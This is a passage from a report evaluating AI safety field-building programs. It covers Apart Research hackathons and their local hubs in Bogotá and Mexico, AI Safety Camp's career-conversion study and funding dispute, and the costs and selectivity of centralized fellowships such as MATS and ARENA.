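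Facilitators' shallow understanding is a harder problem. *Bad omens in current community building* describes an effective altruism course whose organizers invited criticism of the basic arguments. When a student offered some, they thanked the student, gave no satisfying reply, and went on to build on the same arguments. Facilitators who have done research can handle such criticism better, and most of those at Harvard and MIT had done some. But Pathfinder requires only that its fellows know enough to explain the main risks to a beginner, and a sharp beginner will soon ask something they can't answer. A group in that position would do better to leave the question open and invite someone who knows more, instead of carrying on with the syllabus.

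Paul Edwards, a Stanford scholar who helped teach a class on human extinction, objected that the movement's online forums had replaced expert review and cut out academia. Stanford's student group had planned not to approach AI professors who didn't share its concerns. Georgia Tech's group, by contrast, has faculty advisors, met about eight new professors in 2025–26, and has verbal commitments from at least six faculty members to contribute to an AI safety research center. If universities begin to teach alignment and supervise work on it, student groups will have less need to run introductory courses, and their members may finally find supervisors for their projects.

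## Running one research weekend in many cities

A student group whose members keep abandoning projects can join a research weekend that someone else runs, which gives them a deadline, a topic and judges. The nonprofit Apart Research has run more than 50 of these weekends, which it calls sprints or hackathons. They take place online, often with hubs in several cities.

Apart sets the theme, provides the judging and prizes, and follows up with the best teams. The hubs do mostly practical work, so someone with no research background can run one. The organizer in Bogotá was a political scientist who had never been to a hackathon.

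The division of work isn't strict. The Global South AI Safety Hackathon of June 19–21, 2026 had 17 hubs in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Organizers of the Latin American hubs agreed on four subject tracks, and those in Colombia and Mexico recruited judges themselves. Apart can also run a hackathon without hubs. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), planned for December 11–13, is entirely online. A hub without Apart would need its own prize money and a way to get every report judged.

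### From sign-up to submission

Anyone could sign up for Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), a November weekend on how groups of AI agents can fail in ways that single agents don't. On the form, applicants described their experience in AI safety, with "no prior experience" as an option, and could sketch a project. Teams had from Friday until the end of Sunday to upload a PDF report. Code, slides and a recorded presentation were optional.

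The first prize was $2,000. People at the Los Angeles hub could also enter the same project in a local round, which had short presentations, an audience vote and another $4,000 in prizes. Most hubs offer something simpler. The June schedule in Johannesburg had pizza on Friday evening, then two days of work from ten to six, with lunch.

Judges score each report from 1 to 5 for impact, execution and presentation, and write comments for the team. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging a September weekend with 971 sign-ups and 234 reports. Apart expected judges to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each report. At 25 minutes each, reading all 234 once takes nearly 100 hours, and few local groups could arrange that much judging themselves.

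### From a weekend report to a paper

Apart invites the teams behind the best reports, usually the top 5 to 20 percent, to a program called the Studio. According to Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, teams spend about two weeks turning their report into something other people can read, then about four weeks writing a research proposal. The proposal is optional, and people can change teams to write it.

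About 40 percent of Studio participants go on to the Fellowship, where they try to turn the proposal into a published paper. The Fellowship lasts 12 to 24 weeks and takes at least ten hours a week, according to Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community*. Fellows work remotely and normally get no stipend, but Apart gives them computing resources and a research manager. This arrangement suits people with jobs, who make up 74 percent of participants.

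If teams advance at the same rate as individuals and nobody declines, 100 weekend reports lead to 5 to 20 Studio teams and 2 to 8 Fellowship projects, not all of which will become papers.

Apart's totals have grown quickly, but they are hard to compare. The last two columns of the table are worked out from the others.

| Date | Events | Participants | Papers | Papers per event | Papers per 1,000 participants |
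|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 42 | 3,500+ | 22 peer-reviewed | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Early 2026 | 55 | 6,000+ | 22 peer-reviewed | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| October 2026 | 50+ | 8,700+ | 60+ "publications" | about 1.1 | 6.9 |

The fall in early 2026 probably doesn't mean that the weekends got worse. Apart Research was still reporting the same number of papers as in its 2025 funding appeal, so either nobody had updated the count or the newer projects hadn't had time to become papers.

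The later rise is also doubtful. Apart Research's *About*, the source of the newest totals, doesn't describe the 60 publications as peer-reviewed. Apart also employs its own research scientists, and some of the publications may be theirs and have nothing to do with a weekend. (The 1.1 assumes that the number of events was still 55. With more events, it would be lower.)

It is also unclear who counts as a participant. Apart's latest totals include more than 1,700 projects, or one for every five participants. In Bogotá and Mexico, there was about one project for every three people who came. The participant total may therefore include many people who signed up and did little else.

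### What the later months add

A weekend lasts 48 hours, some of which go to sleep, and a fellow then works for at least another 120 to 240 hours with help from people who know what reviewers expect. One undergraduate said that Apart had helped turn "a rough hackathon submission" into a conference paper.

Apart's prices also suggest that most of the work on a paper happens after the weekend. In November 2025, Apart Research told donors that $12,500 would pay for a weekend for more than 300 people, or at most about $42 each, while supporting one fellow cost about $5,000, roughly 120 times as much per person. In its earlier appeal, it priced four peer-reviewed papers at $100,000, or $25,000 each, which is the cost of five fellows. At the time, Apart had 105 fellows and 22 papers, or 4.8 fellows per paper. Its price for a paper therefore seems to cover only the Fellowship, not the weekends where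 Apart found the fellows.

The weekends may still be essential. Without them, Apart would have to choose fellows from application forms, and some of the projects would never have started. Sometimes participants also benefit from a weekend without getting a fellowship. By Apart's account, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics joined METR, the AI evaluation organization, largely because of a weekend that Apart and METR ran together in March 2024. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 event with 70 projects, after which the organizers invited the best teams to show posters at a workshop in Paris less than seven weeks later.

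Comparing teams that narrowly got into the Studio with teams that narrowly missed it would help separate the effect of the mentoring from the effect of selecting good teams. Apart doesn't seem to have published such a comparison. Until it does, a hub that hosted the weekend but didn't help afterwards should claim only a small part of the credit for any paper that follows.

### Bogotá: 33 people and 11 reports

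*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) describes a single hub in unusual detail. Jose Gelves began organizing it six weeks beforehand while working full-time, and rented a large house for the weekend. There were 179 applicants for about 40 places. Gelves asked them which problem they would work on and how they would start, gave priority to those who already knew something about AI safety, and accepted around 60.

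On Friday, 33 people came. By Sunday, 24 were still working, and 12 stayed until five in the morning to finish. In the end, 25 people submitted 11 reports.

Apart named 13 winners and honorable mentions among 216 submissions, and four of them came from the hub. One winning project was a dataset of attacks that armed groups in Colombia carried out with modified commercial drones. Another looked for the steps in an AI model's reasoning that lead to socially biased answers. Six of the hub's 11 reports ranked in the top 20 percent worldwide, where an average hub would have had about two.

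Gelves recommends the application question to other organizers because it "predicts submission quality better than credentials". No figures support this, and most people who gave poor answers didn't get in, so nobody knows what they would have submitted. The hub's success could also come from its mentors, or from having more than four applicants for each place.

Most participants were new to AI safety research, but the survey evidence is partial. Only 13 people answered the pre-event survey. Two of them had published in the field, and nine had at most taken a course or done some reading. Afterwards, 16 of the 33 participants answered Apart's main survey, and 14 of those were trying to move into AI safety work. If none of the other 17 were, the share would be 42 percent instead of 88 percent. Some participants were presumably trying already, given how Gelves chose them. Gelves advises taking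 the figure of 14 "with a pinch of salt".

Several things went wrong:

- Gelves was exhausted by Friday and let a volunteer give the opening talk without checking it. It fell flat, as did the recorded technical introduction that followed.
- Nobody had published a list of participants and their ideas, so forming teams was confusing. At least one strong participant left partly for this reason.
- The internet connection was unreliable, and teams had to pay for their own computing.
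- The best technical mentors were only available online.
- Sunday was the day of a national election. One of the strongest applicants had to work at the polls.

Gelves suggests accepting 50 percent more people than there are places. That wasn't enough here, because only 55 percent of those accepted came. Filling 40 places at that rate would have taken about 73 acceptances.

### Mérida and Guadalajara: two hubs for beginners

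Six organizers spent about three months preparing hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara, according to AI Safety México's *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*. Of the 106 people who registered, 44 attended in Mérida, 18 in Guadalajara and 3 online. They submitted 19 projects. Most participants were students or early in their careers, and none had done AI safety research before.

The organizers held a three-hour practice hackathon on the first day. It showed that many participants expected to build a product, not answer a research question, and mentors then had the rest of the weekend to redirect them. The organizers mostly list things they would do again, such as working in Spanish and having mentors present throughout. (Gelves was apparently wrong to believe only Bogotá had expert mentors all weekend.) The main change they propose is to put more effort into the talks they gave in the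 months before the event. They think the talks improved the proposals, but they had no comparison group without them.

One project ranked in the top 20 percent worldwide and four in the top half. Of 19 average projects, about four would have ranked in the top 20 percent and nine or ten in the top half. The result may still be notable for beginners, as the organizers say. Apart selected one Mexican project, on how a middle-sized power could regulate AI to protect its sovereignty, for the Fellowship.

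### What a local weekend costs

The Mexican organizers give one total for both cities, 38,728 pesos, so the cost of each hub is unknown. The dollar figures below use their exchange rate.

| | Bogotá | Mérida and Guadalajara |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | 33 | 65, including 3 online |
| Projects submitted | 11 | 19 |
| Local cost | $3,430 | about $2,275 |
| Cost per attendee | $104 | $35 |
| Cost per project | $312 | $120 |
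| Projects in the top 20 percent | 6 | 1 |

Much of the difference comes from venue costs. Universities and a state innovation center lent the Mexican venues for free, while Gelves paid $528 for the house. Food was the largest expense in Bogotá, at almost half the total, partly because Gelves had prepaid for 40 people through Sunday. The clearest waste was $177 on LinkedIn ads, which brought in one application.

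The Mexican cost per project is less certain than it looks. Gelves includes a table of all 17 hubs, which lists nine projects for Mérida and five for Guadalajara. Teams reported their own locations, which may explain the missing five. With 14 projects, each would have cost about $163.

Cheap projects aren't necessarily good value. Bogotá spent about $570 for each project that ranked in the top 20 percent, and the Mexican hubs spent $2,275. But the Mexican organizers wanted to introduce beginners to the field, and the ranking doesn't measure whether they succeeded.

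These figures exclude Apart's central costs, which at up to $42 a person could more than double the Mexican cost per attendee. They also exclude the organizers' unpaid time, which may be the largest cost. As a hypothetical example, if each of the six Mexican organizers had worked five hours a week for twelve weeks, their 360 hours would be worth $3,600 at $10 an hour, more than they spent on everything else.

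### What a weekend report shows about its authors

Apart tells participants that "your hackathon output is your application". A clear report with working code used to show that participants could program and write, but it is weaker evidence now that AI tools can do much of both. For example, Gelves, who isn't an engineer, rebuilt the hub's bilingual website with an AI agent and found that it impressed everyone who looked the hub up.

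A report's polish can also affect its other scores. Schipper worried that a well-designed PDF would make the research seem sounder, so Schipper wrote a set of questions that could count only towards the execution score. Schipper's average presentation score still rose from 2.50 on the first four reports to 3.25 on the last four. After rereading the first four, Schipper decided that two had been judged too harshly, though the later reports may also have been clearer.

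Schipper's questions are still useful when an AI has written the text. They include whether an outsider can check the main claim and whether the team admits what its work doesn't show. Only two of Schipper's eight reports fully held up to scrutiny. AI can also help a team make its claims checkable and state the limits of its work, but someone on the team has to notice when the AI is wrong.

Talking to the team would reveal more. A mentor in Guadalajara was impressed that participants could identify where their solutions failed and what they had assumed. A judge could also ask what would happen if one of those assumptions changed. Hub organizers see who does the thinking over the two days and who gives up partway through. Apart would probably choose teams better if it asked the organizers, but its description of how teams advance mentions only the teams' research output. The Studio partly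 makes up for this because six weeks of work is harder to fake than two days of work.

### Six months later

No follow-up of the Colombian or Mexican participants seems to exist yet. Gelves wrote a month after the event, and the Mexican organizers wrote about seven weeks after it. The six-month mark is December 21, 2026.

Earlier weekends are old enough to show whether participants changed careers, but Apart Research acknowledged in November 2025 that it had tracked little data on people at local hubs. Organizers in Paris and at Georgia Tech had told it about several career changes. Apart also counted 30 placements at more than 20 organizations, but it did not separate people who had only attended a weekend from those who had been fellows. Its other evidence on weekends comes mostly from surveys taken soon afterwards. Participants in its early events rated themselves 9.15 percentage points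 closer to working on AI safety, but Apart did not report how many later did so.

Bogotá would be a good place for a first follow-up survey. Gelves could ask all of the roughly 60 people who were accepted what they are doing now, including the 27 or so who never came. Comparing those who came with those who didn't would be rough, because those who stayed away may have been less interested. The comparison would be fairer with people who missed the weekend because of compulsory election work, but Gelves mentions only one. Gelves considers organizers' time the main limit on what the hub can do, so the survey may depend on someone paying for it.

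## Counting the researchers a program produced

AI Safety Camp has had the kind of follow-up that the Bogotá hub still lacks. At the camp, which started in 2018, small teams work part-time on AI safety projects for about three months. By December 2023 it had run eight editions with 74 teams and 251 participants, according to *Funding case*, the organizers' appeal to donors. The organizers have never had much money or many staff, but they paid a consultancy, Arb Research, $10,000 to find out what the camp had achieved. Holton and Yagudin published Arb's assessment in January 2024.

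In the editions of the camp that Arb studied most closely, team members lived in different countries and worked together online, so the camp isn't a network of local workshops. This report uses it as a substitute because nobody has measured a local network as closely.

The camp probably turns more of its participants into researchers than a typical reading group does, since they apply for a place and then spend months on one project. But the camp is online, and meeting in person may have advantages. One alumnus thought the main benefit was a "hero licence", meaning encouragement to see yourself as someone who could do this work, and guessed that this works 20 times better in person.

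### From 21 people to 8

Holton and Yagudin focused on how many new researchers the camp produced. They reasoned that a short program can't do much to change how hard or how well people work in the long run, but it can bring someone into the field.

They first sent a survey to participants from every edition. Only 24 replied, about a tenth of the total, and people with strong feelings about a program are the most likely to answer. So they also looked up the careers of 101 participants from editions 4 to 6, including those who hadn't replied. Participants in these editions had had time to publish, and all three editions took place online, which removed differences between venues.

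Of the 101 people, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and published at least one thing afterwards, not counting their camp project or anything that grew out of it. Some of the 21 would have published anyway. To better estimate the camp's counterfactual effect, Holton and Yagudin excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

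| Evidence | Count | Share | When this would be the conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publication after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% | None of the 21 would have published without it |
| Survey replies calling the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% | People who didn't reply benefited just as often |
| Plausible change of career | 8 of 101 | 7.9% | Holton and Yagudin judged every case correctly |
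| Pivotal replies among all participants | 4 of 249 | 1.6% | The camp converted nobody who didn't reply |

Another eight survey respondents said that the camp had nudged them in a direction they were already taking.

The 1.6 percent is meant as a lower bound, but that holds only if the four respondents are right about the camp's effect on them. Someone who calls the camp pivotal might have entered the field another way a year later. The count of four is also a little uncertain, because Holton and Yagudin elsewhere mention five such respondents, including Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb. Without Leech, the survey result would be three or four out of 23.

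Sam Holton considered 7.9 percent the most reasonable of the four figures and estimated that the camp would convert 5 to 10 percent of its participants if it continued unchanged. Holton gave this range a 70 percent chance of being right. The range reflects Holton's judgment of how far to trust the 7.9 percent and was not calculated with a formula.

The step from 21 to 8 is the weakest part of the estimate, because prior experience is a poor guide to what someone would have done without the camp. The count would exclude a machine learning researcher who moved into safety because of the camp and include a beginner who was about to join the field anyway. Holton and Yagudin described Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, as representative of the eight. They didn't publish their reasoning for each case, so outsiders can't check how many of the decisions were close.

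### What a new researcher cost

The cost per new researcher is the yearly budget divided by the number of people converted:

cost = budget / (participants × conversion rate).

Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and took the budget from the organizers' own proposals, which ran from about $60,000 to $300,000.

| Budget | 5% converted | 10% converted |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
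| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Holton and Yagudin's summary gives only the range from $12,000 to $30,000, which the organizers quoted when they asked for donations. The lower figure pairs the small budget with the low conversion rate, and the higher figure the large budget with the high rate. These pairings would make sense if a better-funded camp converted more people, but Holton and Yagudin had no evidence either way. Without such evidence, the full range of $6,000 to $60,000 is the appropriate one.

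The two budgets were for quite different camps. According to *Funding case*, the small one covered two organizers at $7,000 a month each for four months, plus $2,000 for software, totaling $58,000. It included no stipends and no continuous support for teams once their projects had started. A cost of $6,000 is therefore possible only if the most minimal version of the camp converts people at the highest rate. The large budget, $313,000, covered three organizers for six months and $185,000 in stipends, and was meant for about 120 team members and 40 project leads. Dividing by 120 participants instead of 100 lowers the worst case from $60,000 to about $52,000.

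It would be better to divide what the camp actually spent on editions 4 to 6 by the number of people those editions converted. Holton and Yagudin didn't do this, but there is one relevant number in Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a list of awards from a fund that supports work on catastrophic risks. It gave the camp $85,000 to run a virtual and a physical event. If each of the three editions had cost that much, the result would be

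3 × $85,000 / 8 ≈ $32,000 per new researcher.

This is slightly above the range in Arb's summary. It is only a rough check, since the grant covered more than an online camp and may not have been the only income.

Holton and Yagudin calculated that the same fund paid an average of $53,000 a year to people who were learning to do safety research. Even if every grant had produced a new researcher, the camp would have looked similar in cost or cheaper. But many people need both the camp and a grant. One alumnus described going from the camp to an introductory course, then to MATS, and then to about a year of independent research on a grant. The camp's $12,000 to $30,000 was only the first part of what that career cost, and MATS could count the same person as a success too.

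### How much eight people can tell

Eight is a small number, and another 101 participants with the same prospects might easily have included five converts or twelve. A 95 percent interval gives a sense of how far chance alone could have moved the result. The simplest formula for it is unreliable when the count is this low, so it is better to use a version that the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927. With p = 8/101, n = 101 and z = 1.96, it gives

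(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) ≈ (0.098 ± 0.056) / 1.038,

or about 4 to 15 percent.

That range is wider than Holton's 5 to 10 percent, so the cost range is wider too. The small budget comes to $4,000 per new researcher at 15 percent. The large one comes to $75,000 at 4 percent, or almost $190,000 at the survey's 1.6 percent.

Even the wider interval is too narrow, because it assumes that Holton and Yagudin classified all 101 people correctly and that each person's outcome was independent of the others'. Camp participants worked in teams, and one good project leader may have helped several people into the field.

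### The missing comparison group

The study's main problem is that it has no comparison group, and more participants wouldn't have fixed that. Holton and Yagudin acknowledged that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety and may not have needed the camp.

The obvious comparison group for the participants is the applicants the camp turned away. There must have been many, since 229 people applied to join teams in 2022 alone, more than twice the number of participants Arb tracked over three editions. Holton and Yagudin could have searched for the rejected applicants' publications in the same way. If 3 percent of those applicants had also gone from no research experience to a first publication, the camp's effect would be about 5 percentage points instead of 8, and each new researcher would cost about 60 percent more. If the camp had rejected the weaker applicants, the true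 effect would be smaller still.

Publication is also an imperfect sign that someone has become a researcher. A single paper on AI, possibly unrelated to safety, was enough to count, but some safety researchers publish little because their employers keep the work private. The rule against counting follow-on work may also have excluded some of the camp's best results. Holton and Yagudin considered Lucius Bushnaq the most impactful of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. Bushnaq wrote that the research from the sixth edition still influenced Apollo Research's work. If Bushnaq had published only on that line of work, the tracking method would have missed it.

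Arb's measure, like any measure of conversion, does not count how much sooner a program gets someone into the field. A commenter from MATS replied that much of that program's value comes from speeding up people who might have become researchers anyway. The camp has such cases too. Ariel Gil, whose organization AI Standards Lab began as a camp project, guessed that without the camp, full-time work in the field would have come at least a year later. Holton and Yagudin also did not try to judge the quality of the new researchers' work. Other evaluators account for quality by using the quality-adjusted researcher year, a year of work by a researcher of a fixed reference quality.

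The cost estimate combines conversion rates from editions 4 to 6 with budgets for future editions, but the camp had changed in between. Earlier teams had more established mentors. By the ninth edition, less experienced researchers proposed projects, chose their own team members and led the work. These changes might have made the camp better or worse, but there is little reason to expect exactly the same conversion rate.

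### Paying for one's own evaluation

Arb's independence was also in doubt. Its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were alumni with friends in the camp's community. They and the camp's organizers could comment on the draft.

The assessment disclosed all this at the beginning. Remmelt Ellen, who then ran the camp with Linda Linsefors, explained that Leech had stepped back and put Holton in charge because Holton had no connection to the camp. Ellen still advised readers to take the result "with a grain of salt". Linsefors said that they had asked for an honest evaluation, partly to test their own beliefs, and were unlikely to pay Arb again whatever it found.

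A commenter on the AI Safety Camp appeal doubted that this was enough. People feel indebted to whoever pays them, even once, and an evaluator has future clients to think about. That is a good reason to distrust the judgment calls, especially the eight plausible career changes. It matters less for the arithmetic, because Holton and Yagudin published the counts, including the unflattering 4 out of 249, so anyone can redo the sums. Holton also reported being surprised by the result, having expected to find that almost everyone was already on the way into the field.

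### Papers, jobs and organizations

The organizers defend the camp mostly by pointing to what alumni did next. The camp's papers include work on goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal, and on how reinforcement learning systems behave when their environment can predict their choices. The organizers count about 50 research outputs, including forum posts as well as papers.

In an early 2025 fundraiser, AI Safety Camp listed alumni positions by employer. The list totals 29 jobs, a dozen internships, scholarships and contracts, and at least 16 founders of ten organizations. The ten include Arb Research; Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models; and BlueDot Impact, which took over the Cambridge course. The organizers said they considered positions at OpenAI a net negative for the world and had serious concerns about other leading AI companies, so they wouldn't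 count every job on the list as a success.

These records are useful, but they correspond to the 21 in Arb's study, not the 8. They cover all editions, one person may have held several of the positions, and nobody asked what each person would have done otherwise. Some other figures from Arb's survey come closer to measuring what the camp contributed. Of 20 people, 14 had put their camp project on later applications, and two of those 14 thought it had been crucial to getting a grant or a job. The median respondent had been in contact with five other participants since.

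Projects that began at the camp had received about $1.4 million in later grants by the time of the 2025 fundraiser. Two of the eleven funded projects received about 65 percent of that money, with $594,000 going to one on policy for high-risk AI and $305,000 to one arguing that advanced AI is inherently unsafe. A grant shows only that a funder liked the idea, but if the value of research is as uneven as the funding, the average cost per researcher is a poor guide to whether a particular edition was worth running. One outstanding alumnus could justify several years of the camp, and an edition without one might achieve very little.

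### The funding dispute of 2023 and 2024

The camp had received grants from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. After the collapse, the organizers froze $255,000 in case they had to pay it back. They also had to freeze a year's worth of salaries, their operations coordinator left, and Ellen and Linsefors ran the ninth edition as volunteers. In January 2024, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) announced in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they wouldn't run a tenth without funding.

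Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, suspected that funders had good reasons for saying no, and set out what these might be:

- Better-known programs such as MATS now attracted the strongest applicants.
- Only two of the eight papers that the organizers listed dated from 2022 or later, and neither had appeared at a top conference.
- Most of a program's value probably comes from a few exceptional people, so counting researchers is the wrong measure.
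- Ellen had promoted another writer's arguments that advanced AI can never be controlled, which Kwa thought were very probably worthless.

Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, then explained that refusal. He had looked at the project leads and their plans for an upcoming edition, found few that seemed promising, and considered funding only those. He was happy with the fund's grants to earlier camps but expected much less from those after 2021, so unlike Arb, he didn't want to rely on the camp's past record.

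Linsefors answered most of these points. She argued that believing only programs like MATS are worth running requires believing that only the top talent matters and that selective programs never reject anyone worth accepting. She wasn't sure about the first claim and thought the second was absurd. Some camp participants later got into MATS, which suggests that the camp finds people whom MATS would not yet have recognized. The camp is also open to people who can't leave a job for three months. The list of papers covered only the camp's direct output, and many alumni had other publications. She and Ellen each accepted projects independently, and Linsefors accepted most of them.

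Alumni also defended the camp. One, who now worked at Apollo, had donated €5,000 because the lack of funding "seemed insane", and estimated that four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had been to a camp. Another thought the camp was less valuable than MATS but so much cheaper that it was clearly worth continuing. Linsefors mentioned one participant in the previous edition who regretted joining because learning something else would have been a better use of the time.

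The two sides were partly answering different questions. The alumni showed that earlier editions had launched some good careers, which Habryka didn't dispute. Habryka doubted whether new project leads could do the same, and neither Arb's data nor the alumni could settle that. Someone could settle it now by tracking the careers of people from the eighth and ninth editions, who have had two to three years to publish.

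The fundraiser brought in just enough to pay both organizers for one more edition. The ninth edition was the largest so far, with 159 participants, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

By January 2025 the organizers were asking for money again. The Field Building Blog's *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising*, by a former participant, attributed the camp's trouble raising money to how it was organized and presented rather than to its results. According to the post, donors couldn't fund technical research without also funding campaigns to pause AI, and some grantmakers didn't want to be associated with Ellen's public positions. The post also argued that the bar for project leads was probably too low, and that stipends took up money that could have kept the organizers employed. Ellen replied that each organizer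 spent at least half their time on work for the whole camp, and that separate fundraising could split people into factions.

The blogger also warned that donors seemed to be holding back because other donors were. If so, perhaps only one of five donors who refused actually assessed the program, which would make funding less reliable as evidence of a program's quality.

AI Safety Camp ran its tenth edition from January to April 2025 and published the results that September. The projects varied widely. One team tested simple detectors for deception inside language models and submitted a workshop paper after about six weeks. Another handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months. Abram Demski, a founder of the Los Angeles group that preceded MIRIx, gave his team weekly talks and individual meetings, and two of the four other members co-authored his paper. A team of 23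 tried to interpret AI models that predict sequences of numbers and reported preliminary results.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund became the camp's main supporter that year. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* lists the fund's 2025 award as $90,000, plus up to $110,000 to match other donations.

The eleventh edition, from January to April 2026, had 27 projects. AI Safety Camp said that leads of research projects now needed previous research experience, such as a year of a doctorate or an earlier safety program. The projects it described included a study of how AI agents collude in market games, a simulated market in permits for large training runs, and a YouTube channel about losing control of AI. In Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, the organizers set a minimum of $20,000 for the next edition and promised to examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously.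 Linsefors has gone back to research. The Long-Term Future Fund, which turned the camp down, announced in *Closing the LTFF* that it is closing.

Arb's survey remains the best evidence on conversion, although its most recent tracked participants attended about four years ago.

### What a local group should write down

Arb had to reconstruct people's histories from the internet years later. A local group can avoid most of that work by keeping a short record from the start, as long as it asks applicants for permission to contact them again.

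| When | About whom | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Everyone | Courses, research experience and publications so far; plans for the next year if not accepted |
| Selection | Everyone | Accepted or turned away, and how close the decision was |
| One year later | Everyone, including those turned away and those who dropped out | Current work, other programs attended, anything written |
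| Three years later | The same people | The same questions, and what they think they would have done without the group |

The people turned away matter most because they are the comparison group, but their records are the first to disappear from a group's files. Georgia Tech's group turned down about 190 applications in 2025–26. Near misses are the most informative because they differ least from the people who got in. If a group has more good applicants than places, it can fill the last few places by lottery, which removes the selection effect among the applicants in the draw. An open meeting that turns nobody away can only compare attendees with people who signed up and never came, which is a rougher comparison.

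Organizers need to record participants' prior experience before the first meeting. People remember their earlier plans differently once they know how things turned out, and Arb cut its count from 21 to 8 based entirely on what people had done beforehand. The one-year follow-up is useful mainly because people's email addresses still work and they remember what they did. Waiting three years gives a beginner time to finish a first paper or start a doctorate.

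A single group will still learn little about its conversion rate. Suppose it accepts 20 people and turns away 20 similar ones, and three years later five of those accepted and two of those turned away do alignment research. The difference is 15 percentage points, but a simple 95 percent interval runs from about −8 to 38, so the group may have had no effect. If ten such groups pooled their records and found the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between about 8 and 22 points. They could pool their records only if they had all asked the same questions, so whoever funds them should provide the form.

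## Choosing between local groups and centralized programs

A funder could spend the same money on ten local groups or on a few places in a centralized program. A student with a free summer may have to choose between running a group at home and doing a fellowship in London or Berkeley. Nobody seems to have compared the two options directly, and most of the evidence comes from what the programs publish about themselves.

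### MIRI's own workshops

MIRI ran centralized workshops before it paid for local ones. It lists 27 centralized workshops from November 2012 to July 2018, all in Berkeley except one in Oxford. The workshops for which it names participants had 4 to 17 people each, including staff, with an average of 10 or 11.

The early workshops lasted at least a week and had some of the clearest results. A three-week workshop in April 2013 led to a paper on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. The paper was about programs that cooperate anyway because they can prove things about each other. At a workshop that July, participants proved that if a method of learning mathematics from examples comes to believe every true statement of the form "all numbers have this checkable property," it can end up giving zero probability to more complicated true statements.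 Demski attended the July workshop, nine months before the first meeting in Los Angeles.

In 2015 MIRI held six three-day introductory workshops. Four MIRI researchers attended all six, and the attendee lists name 40 other people, each of whom came once. At least six of the 40 (15 percent) had ties to a MIRIx group: Garrabrant, Demski, Evan Lloyd and Siddharth Bhaskar, who wrote the Benford paper together; Eisenstat, who came from the Waterloo group; and Kosoy, who was at some point a contact for Tel Aviv. MIRI would have invited some of them anyway, since it already knew Demski.

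The lists also include people who later became prominent, such as Jan Leike, who went on to lead alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. But Leike was already at the Australian National University, where Hutter's group was based, when he attended in June 2015. For most workshops after that year, MIRI lists topics instead of results, and it doesn't say how many people it turned away.

MIRI's summer fellowship has a stronger record, perhaps because people stayed longer. The 2015 session brought MIRI three researchers, two of them part-time, and a later one led to the paper on learned optimization.

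### Six programs today

MATS had 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest program so far, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The program has become much harder to get into. It made offers to 5.7 percent of applicants that summer, whereas Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, put the acceptance rate at about 15 percent in January 2024. For summer 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, plus housing, food and travel. A year earlier, the stipend and computing budget totaled $27,000.

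ARENA's five-week course in London received 571 applications for its mid-2026 round. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished. ARENA reports that participants thought learning all the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average.

LASR Labs, also in London, puts people in teams of three or four to write a paper in 13 weeks. It offers £15,000 for living expenses, along with food, office space and flights. Its recent work includes three papers at the main 2025 conference of NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences. LASR Labs doesn't seem to publish how many people apply.

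Anthropic announced its Fellows Program as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now lasts four months. Almeida (2026) lists a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month in computing, or roughly $125,000 per fellow over the four months. More than 80 percent of the first cohort published research. But the program is no longer only about safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks for reinforcement learning and for the performance of machine learning systems, so a fellow's later job at an AI company may have nothing to do with alignment.

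SPAR started in a student group, the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS), which matched 38 participants with 12 researchers in spring 2023. It borrowed its format and name from a similar program at Stanford. According to BASIS's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR)*, the organizers then wanted to run it centrally for many universities because groups that tried research projects on their own had too few organizers and struggled to find mentors. SPAR's organizers also thought that graduate students with good project ideas could supervise undergraduates, even if MATS wouldn't accept them as mentors.

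Kairos later took over SPAR, which is part-time and remote. The latest round had 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. SPAR grew more than tenfold in about three years, which would have been hard for a group of Berkeley students to manage.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, runs invitation-only Alignment Workshops for people who are already established. Its *Past Events* page lists eight since February 2023, in cities from New Orleans to Seoul. The first brought together 80 leading machine learning researchers for two days. The *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form* says people should not expect a reply.

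The table puts the latest figures together. A dash means that the program doesn't seem to publish the figure.

| Program | Applicants | Admitted | Support per person | Papers | Jobs in the field | Participants' own estimate of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 2,203 | 126 offers (5.7%) | $43,200, plus housing and food | 215+ in four years | 75% of alumni from before 2026 | 78% say a publication "possibly" or "probably" depended on it |
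| ARENA | 571 | 27 started (4.7%) | — | — | 6 of 26, all arranged beforehand | Saved 4.6 weeks of study |
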